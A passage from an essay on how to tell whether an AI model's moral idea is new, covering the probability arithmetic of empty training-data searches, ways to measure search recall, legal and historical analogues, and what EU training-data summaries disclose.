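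Agreeing on the entries would also be hard. Even in mathematics, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions that Feng and colleagues collected answered the wrong question, and Erdős's own wording of one problem was flawed. Moral questions depend on words such as "harm" and "autonomy", whose meaning is often part of the dispute. Two people could therefore agree that an old passage answers a question but disagree about whether the model answered the same one.

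Mathematics also differs from ethics in that proofs can be checked. Once someone finds Pommerenke's comment between two theorems, a mathematician can work through it and establish that it settles problem 1043. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, although, as Feng and colleagues point out, this doesn't show whether the proof is new. Ethics has no procedure for showing that an argument has succeeded. Philosophers keep working on a question after someone has answered it well, and the author of a good answer has no clear occasion to announce that the question is settled. A good answer from 1985 can therefore go unnoticed among a hundred others, even if no one has refuted it.

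For the same reason, ethics leaves few records of failed attempts. A geometer can say that specialists tried and failed to build a counterexample, but philosophers rarely report spending years looking for an argument without finding one. Parfit is an exception. In *Reasons and Persons*, he looked for a theory of population ethics that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without other unacceptable results. He called it Theory X, admitted that he had not found it, and left the problem to other philosophers, many of whom have worked on it since. If a model produced a convincing Theory X, it would be hard to believe that someone had published it decades ago without any of them noticing.

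The refusal principle is much more like problem 1089. It is narrow, an intelligent person could work it out in an afternoon, and there is no sign that anyone was looking for it before the program derived it. An author who mentioned it in passing would have had no reason to draw attention to it. Most of the moral ideas that models produce are probably of this kind, so the searcher has to allow for an earlier statement that no expert remembers.

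## What it shows when a search finds nothing

An empty search result can prove that a particular string is absent from the training data if the index is complete. For an idea, an empty result is only evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how likely an earlier statement was before the search and how often the search misses statements that are there.

### A missing string and a missing idea

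Suppose a searcher divides the principle about refused treatment into four parts and writes 20 wordings of each. Combining them gives 160,000 sentences, which infini-gram could check in less than an hour. If none of them occurs, the searcher has proved that those sentences are absent. But the data could still include a doctor's memoir that makes the same point in a two-page story about one patient.

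Proving that an idea is absent from training data requires reading all of it. Anderson and Anderson could do that because their program learned from four cases. Only a judge model could read trillions of tokens, and it would still miss some statements, as Spiesberger and colleagues' judge did. An empty result from a corpus that size therefore makes an earlier statement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

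### How much less likely

Let a be the probability, before the search, that the corpus contains an earlier statement, and let r be the chance that the search finds one if it is there. Imagine 1,000 surprising moral ideas for which a = 0.9 and r = 0.8. The corpus contains earlier statements of 900 of them, and the search finds 720 and misses 180. It also finds nothing for the 100 ideas that have no earlier statement. So the search comes up empty 280 times, and in 180 of those cases, or 64 percent, an earlier statement exists. The general formula is

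probability after an empty result = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

The numerator is the share of ideas whose earlier statement the search misses. The denominator adds the share that have no earlier statement. The formula assumes that someone has read the candidates and thrown out the false matches. If r is 0.99, the search misses 9 of the 900, and the probability falls to 9/109, or about 8 percent.

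| Chance that the search finds an existing statement (r) | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.9 | If a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 8% | 50% |

If a is 0.9 and a search finds an existing earlier statement four times out of five, an idea is still more likely to be old than new when the search finds nothing. To bring the probability that it is old below 5 percent, r would have to be above 0.994.

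The same calculation is simpler with odds, because an empty result multiplies the odds that an earlier statement exists by 1 − r. If r is 0.8, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 1.8 to 1. Searchers who disagree about a can still agree that the search cut the odds to a fifth of their previous value.

The value of r can be much higher than recall because the search has to find only one earlier statement. If a search has an independent 30 percent chance of finding each of five statements, r is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. An empty result is therefore much stronger evidence against many earlier statements than against a single one. But the chances are seldom independent. If all five statements describe patients as "incompetent", and no query uses that word or anything close to it, the search could miss all five.

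Repeating a search helps less when both searches tend to miss the same ideas. Two searches that each miss 20 percent of ideas will together miss only 4 percent if they fail independently, but still 20 percent if they always fail on the same ones. A second search is most useful if it differs from the first in method, language and the person who writes the queries.

### Measuring how often a search misses

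Searchers can estimate r by running the search on ideas with known earlier statements. A colleague could choose 60 such ideas, each with a passage in the corpus that expresses it in unfamiliar words. Or the colleague could write the passages and add them to the copy of the corpus that the search tool uses, which doesn't require retraining the model. The searchers would then receive the 60 ideas in modern wording, mixed with others that have no known precedent. Without the others, they would know there was always something to find and would keep looking until they found it.

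If the search finds all 60 ideas, its miss rate is probably below 5 percent. A search that really missed 5 percent of ideas would find all 60 only 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). As a rule of thumb, after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is very likely below 3/n, so showing that a search misses less than 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a miss. Even a few misses weaken the result a good deal. With three misses in 60 trials, the observed rate is 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent.

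A search with a perfect score on 60 trials may still have only a 95 percent chance of finding an earlier statement that exists (r = 0.95). If the probability that one exists was 90 percent before the search (a = 0.9), an empty result could still leave a 31 percent chance that one exists.

The test also has to be as hard as the real search, and it usually won't be. People can test only with earlier statements they already know, often because the author is famous or the wording is clear, and those are easier to find. Planted passages tend to be easy to find too. Someone writing one will probably state the whole principle in one paragraph, in current vocabulary, whereas a country priest might have put half of it in a sermon about something else.

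Suppose the search finds all 48 of the easy passages in a 60-passage test and half of the 12 hard ones. The measured r is 0.9. Now suppose that only one in five of the statements nobody knows about is easy. For those, r is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. With a at 0.9, the chance that an earlier statement exists after an empty result is 47 percent using the measured r, but 78 percent using the r for unknown statements. This kind of error is likely because people usually search for an idea only after experts have failed to recognise it, so any earlier statement is probably a hard one to find.

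Better test passages would be earlier statements that experts overlooked until someone later found them. Searchers could be given Foot's tram case to see whether they find Welzel's goods wagon, or Parfit's conclusion to see whether they find McTaggart's earlier version. This works only if they don't already know the connection, and the training data of a language model that helps with the search may well mention it. Recently discovered precedents are therefore safer. Results should also be reported separately for each type of passage, since a search that finds every modern English passage may find few from eighteenth-century Germany.

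Two teams can also estimate recall without a list of known statements. If one team finds 20 earlier statements of a common idea, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team found half of what the first found. If the teams' chances of finding a statement are independent, the second team probably found about half of all the statements, so there are about 30 in total. The first team's recall would then be about 67 percent. But if both teams find the easy statements and miss the hard ones, their lists will overlap more and the recall estimate will be too high.

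### What lawyers and historians do

Lawyers in large American lawsuits often have to find every relevant document in a collection too big to read. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron tested how well they do this. The lawyers in one case searched about 40,000 documents and kept refining their queries until they believed they had at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not returned and estimated that the lawyers had found only about 20 percent of the relevant documents.

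Vocabulary caused much of the trouble. The lawyers searched for "accident", a word that critics of the people involved tended to use, while those who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". Moral writing has the same problem, since one author writes "paternalism" where another writes "looking after people".

Lawyers now often check a search by drawing a random sample of the documents it discarded, which they call an elusion test. Suppose a search of a million emails finds 8,000 relevant ones. A reviewer reads 2,000 of the discarded emails and finds four relevant ones, or 0.2 percent. That suggests the search missed about 2,000, so its recall, the share of all relevant emails that it found, was about 80 percent. In a 2018 order in an antitrust case about chicken prices, a federal court described recall of roughly 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate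 review. The order also required an expert to check a sample without knowing how the first reviewers had classified each document.

An elusion test is nearly useless for a rare moral idea. If a corpus has 10 billion passages and someone reads 2,000 of the discarded ones without finding the idea, the rule of thumb puts the share that contain it below 0.15 percent. Up to 15 million passages could still contain it. The legal standard is also too low for this purpose. Missing a fifth of the relevant emails may not change the outcome of a lawsuit if the rest contain the same evidence, but a single overlooked passage is enough to refute a claim that an idea is new.

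Historians face a similar question when a source fails to mention something. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos gave rules for such arguments from silence in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). An author's silence counts against a supposed fact if the author meant to record every fact of that kind and knew them all, or if the fact would have struck the author too forcibly to be left out. Even then, authors can omit what we would expect them to mention. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius, which killed his uncle, in two letters that never name Pompeii or Herculaneum.

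We can use these rules to judge r without a test, because they concern how likely a mention would be if the thing were real. A training corpus fits the first rule poorly because nobody assembled it as a complete record of moral thought. Some works inside it fit better. A textbook chapter that tries to list every proposed standard for overriding a patient's refusal would probably include the refusal principle if its author knew of it. If several such surveys leave the principle out, bioethicists probably weren't discussing it. But a survey covers only what its author has read, so its omission is weak evidence that no obscure pamphlet stated the principle.

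### Searching only a sample

Meaning-based search takes a lot of computation, so researchers may search only a small part of a corpus, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If an idea appears in one document, a random 1 percent sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. Even a perfect search of that sample would have an r of 0.01, and an empty result would lower the probability that the corpus contains the idea from 90 percent to 89.9 percent.

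If n documents state the idea, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being in the sample, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This reaches 95 percent at n = 299. If a perfect search of the sample finds nothing, that is good evidence that fewer than about 300 documents in the full corpus state the idea. This threshold falls to 29 documents for a 10 percent sample and 5 for a sample of half the corpus.

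Independence matters here too. If someone samples whole websites and all 300 statements are on the same forum, the chance of including any of them is still only 1 percent. Identical copies may not help either, because developers often remove them. Anthropic says in a notice on how it trains its models that preparing the data can include deleting passages that appear repeatedly. So 300 websites with the same essay might count as one document, unlike 300 statements of the idea by people using their own words.

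Searching a sample of the training data is therefore a reasonable way to check whether an idea was common there, but a poor way to check whether anyone had stated it at all.

### How likely was an earlier statement?

Nobody has measured *a* for moral ideas. Of the 13 Erdős problems that Feng and colleagues' AI agent solved as intended, nine turned out to have earlier solutions, which would put *a* at about 0.7 for little-studied problems in mathematics. It may well be higher in ethics, since people have written about right and wrong for more than two thousand years and don't need a degree to do so. But it should be lower for ideas about new situations, such as who may read a dead parent's email, which few writers before the 1990s had any reason to consider.

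What an empty search shows also depends on how easily a model can go beyond what it has read. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025) that this is harder in normative domains, which concern what people should do or value. Truths about the physical world don't contradict one another, and many follow from others, so a model can use some of what it has read to correct or complete the rest. If it reads that a ship left Bristol on 3 May and took 40 days to cross the Atlantic, it can work out when the ship arrived, even if no page gives the date.

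Queloz thinks that moral truths may not fit together in this way, because real values can conflict. Honesty and kindness both matter, but we can know this and still not know what to say to a dying friend who asks whether her life was a success. If moral truths are less systematic, a model can rely less on the ones it has read to work out others.

This is a reason to set a high bar, but a limited one, because Queloz's argument is about finding the truth, and a model can produce a new moral claim that is false. So the argument applies mainly to claims that good readers find convincing as well as surprising. Parts of ethics may also be fairly systematic. Anderson and Anderson's program generalised correctly from a handful of cases, although it helped that every case used the same three duties. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are weak evidence against Queloz's argument, because mathematics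 is about as systematic as a subject can be.

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, putting the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that philosophy needs almost no experiments, so progress wouldn't have to wait for them. Another is that humans seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they move too far away for anyone to see. Evolution gave us this ability as a by-product of selection for reproduction, while developers could train for it directly.

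The essay describes ways to do that. In one, philosophers would grade models on how well the models reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions, and the best models would then grade the next generation. This depends on graders recognising philosophy better than their own. In another plan, which the essay credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several AIs that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, then ask that AI the philosophical questions.

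Ideas from a system trained like this would depend less on particular texts, so a should be lower for them. But the essay is describing a system that people could build. It rates current models' philosophical answers below those of PhD students and above those of most undergraduates. Undergraduates rarely have a good philosophical idea that nobody has published, which suggests that a is fairly high for current models.

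The essay also comes closer to Queloz in suggesting that careful reasoning might make a system's beliefs consistent without correcting the mistakes it started from, and that the right starting intuitions may be indispensable in morality. Queloz goes further, arguing that if values really conflict, a perfectly tidy moral theory may have left something out.

A searcher might reasonably start with an a of 0.9 or more for a simple rule about everyday life, and closer to 0.5 for an intricate argument about a new situation. These values are guesses, and they affect the result. If a search with an r of 0.95 finds nothing, a starting value of 0.5 leaves a 5 percent chance of an earlier statement, while 0.99 leaves an 83 percent chance. Searchers should write down their guess before searching and also give the result for several other values.

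### Text that outsiders cannot search

The chance of finding an earlier statement also depends on how much of the training corpus the searcher can reach. If a statement in the full corpus has a 60 percent chance of being in the searchable part, r can't exceed 0.6, however good the search is. If a is 0.9, there would still be at least a 78 percent chance that the statement exists after a search finds nothing.

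Outsiders can't estimate that percentage for the leading commercial models. But EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which show what kinds of text a search of the open web would miss. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Both list Common Crawl as a source, so a searcher can at least start there.

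Both companies also trained on private datasets from third parties, which they describe only in general terms. Anthropic's notice mentions non-public datasets from businesses, which could include a hospital chain's training manual. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 adds that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts". Printed books probably matter more for ethics than for programming, because much moral philosophy has never been free to read online.

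OpenAI reports that its training data includes more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts. A sermon or lecture that nobody published as text could therefore be in the training data. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of their work. If one of them was a doctor, an example about a reluctant patient might have contained the refusal principle.

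Both companies also train on some of their users' conversations. A nurse might tell a chatbot about a rule she devised for when a patient refuses treatment, and a later model might repeat it to another user, who would not find it on the web.

Synthetic text creates a different difficulty. OpenAI generated some of its training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic generated some with models it never released. If one of these models reworded a web page, a searcher might find the original by its meaning but not by its words. If the model came up with the idea itself, a search of everything people have written would correctly find nothing, and the searcher would wrongly credit the idea to the newer model trained on that text.

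A search can also miss the newest text. Some of GPT-6 Astra's data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release. The Common Crawl snapshots that Xu and colleagues indexed are from early 2025, so a search of them would miss more than a year of writing.

Anthropic's notice covers results from web search providers separately from the sources it lists for training, so the searcher also needs a record of any pages the model looked up while answering.

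### What the EU's rules require and reveal

Developers have had to publish these summaries since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before then. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage of training, including the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining.

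The amount of detail depends on the source:

| Type of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Whether there are fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of any that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text or images |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type |
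| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer scraped | Names of the crawlers, dates, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Other sources, such as books the developer scanned | A description in words |

Developers don't have to list individual works or say how much of the data came from each source. They also don't have to describe pages that a model retrieves while answering, unless it learns from them, although the Commission acknowledges that such pages may significantly influence the output. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether a particular article was in the corpus, even if the developer followed every rule. The Commission's reason is that the law requires a summary and protects trade secrets.

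The list of domains would be the most useful part for a searcher, but it is often missing. If it included a forum for intensive-care nurses, someone could search that forum directly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl also didn't say which version, so a searcher wouldn't know which snapshots to check. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month later, gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources.

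AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries by early December 2026, along with 46 models that seemed to need one and had none. It grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, an A and an A+. These grades mainly reflect how well a summary helps people exercise legal rights such as copyright, but the details missing from the summaries are often the ones a searcher needs.

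The summaries may improve because the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. But the office will check only whether a summary follows the template, not whether the company trained on a particular work.

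If a domain is not on the list, the Commission recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped it for training. Compliance is voluntary, and the Commission mainly has copyright holders in mind. But it also names scientific research among the interests the summaries serve, so someone tracing a moral idea could reasonably ask.

A developer could offer much better evidence without releasing its corpus. Outsiders could submit an idea, a set of queries, and some test passages they had written. The developer would plant the passages in the corpus, run the search, and report any matches, along with how many of the planted passages the search found.
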